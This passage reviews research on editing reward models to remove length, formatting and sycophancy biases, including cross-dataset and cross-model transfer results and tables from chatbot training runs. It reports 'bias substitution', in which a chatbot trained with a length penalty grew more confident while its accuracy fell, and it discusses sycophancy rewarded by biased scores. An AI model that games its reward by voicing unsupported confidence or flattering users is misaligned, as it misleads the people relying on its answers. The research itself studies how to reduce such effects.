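Removing directions one after another can bring an earlier one back. Removing (1, 0) from a head of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Then removing (1, 1) leaves (−2, 2), which depends on the first coordinate again, now with the opposite sign. Fein and colleagues avoid this by making the directions perpendicular before removing them. Liu and colleagues apply their edits in sequence without this step, so a later edit can partly undo an earlier one. They check the combined head's accuracy but don't require it to stay uncorrelated with every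 attribute.

### The same edit on new data

An edit that works on one dataset may fail on another. Liu and colleagues' sycophancy edit lowered a Mistral reward model's accuracy on all three benchmarks, by 0.7 to 1.4 points. When they applied the edit that had done best on the original data to every dataset, the average gains were 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points. Choosing an edit separately for each dataset gave average gains of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, which were larger on two of the three benchmarks. This selection needs little data, since 100 pairs led to the same choice as the full set in 89% of trials.

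Edits can also fail to transfer between models. Sun and colleagues applied formatting features found in the Skywork model to Tulu, another reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, and the average fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Features chosen for Tulu itself raised the average to 68.1%. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu uses some of the Skywork features to judge clarity or structure.

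When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for several biases together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. For open-ended requests, they calculated a new length direction instead of reusing the one from maths, then had each reward model pick the best of 64 replies. According to a judge that corrects for length, the picks improved for four of the five models but got worse for the Ai2 model. The correlation between the Ai2 model's scores and length had still moved closer to zero, from −0.06 to −0.01, so reducing that correlation does not guarantee better picks.

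A measure that mixes prompts can be misleading. Fein and colleagues tested an existing length correction that works on scores instead of hidden states. Across all prompts together, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among replies to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The same-prompt figure matters more because people and reward models choose between replies to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues' covariance also mixes prompts. When they estimated it from differences between paired replies instead, the gains from one edit fell to 2.3, −0.8 and −0.7 points, so basing the calculation on same-prompt comparisons did not improve the results.

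### When a chatbot trains on the edited score

A benchmark contains a fixed set of replies, but training pushes a chatbot towards whatever replies get the highest edited score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot with a reward that penalised length. Although the penalty was not a head edit, it also reduced one attribute's contribution to the score. As the penalty increased, the average reply shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended quiz questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

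Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Expressions of doubt take up words, so a penalty on length discourages them, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. They also prove that no benchmark of fixed replies can rule the problem out. They construct four cases that share a reward model, an edit and benchmark results, and differ only in the chatbot's starting point. The edit succeeds in the first case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, shifts the bias elsewhere in the third and overcorrects in the fourth.

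A survey of 30 published methods for removing bias from reward models found too little reported about any of them to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. It recommends testing an edited reward model on replies selected or trained to score highly, with at least two different chatbots, while tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. When the same paper retested the length edit from *One Bias After Another* by selecting the highest-scoring replies, quality still improved for four of the five reward models.

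Liu and colleagues ran much of this test. They trained each of two chatbots twice, once with the original Mistral reward model and once with the edited one, and had an AI judge rate the replies to 100 new prompts.

| Chatbot and reward model | Average words | Unnecessarily long | Sycophantic | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 331 | 74% | 8% | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited | 285 | 58% | 4% | 4.53 |
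| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 318 | 70% | 11% | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited | 291 | 55% | 3% | 4.01 |

The edited rewards produced shorter replies with no clear loss of quality, though the differences in sycophancy amount to only a few replies. Based on the length-penalty experiment, we would expect side effects such as unsupported confidence. The judge rated this too, but Liu and colleagues do not report the ratings.
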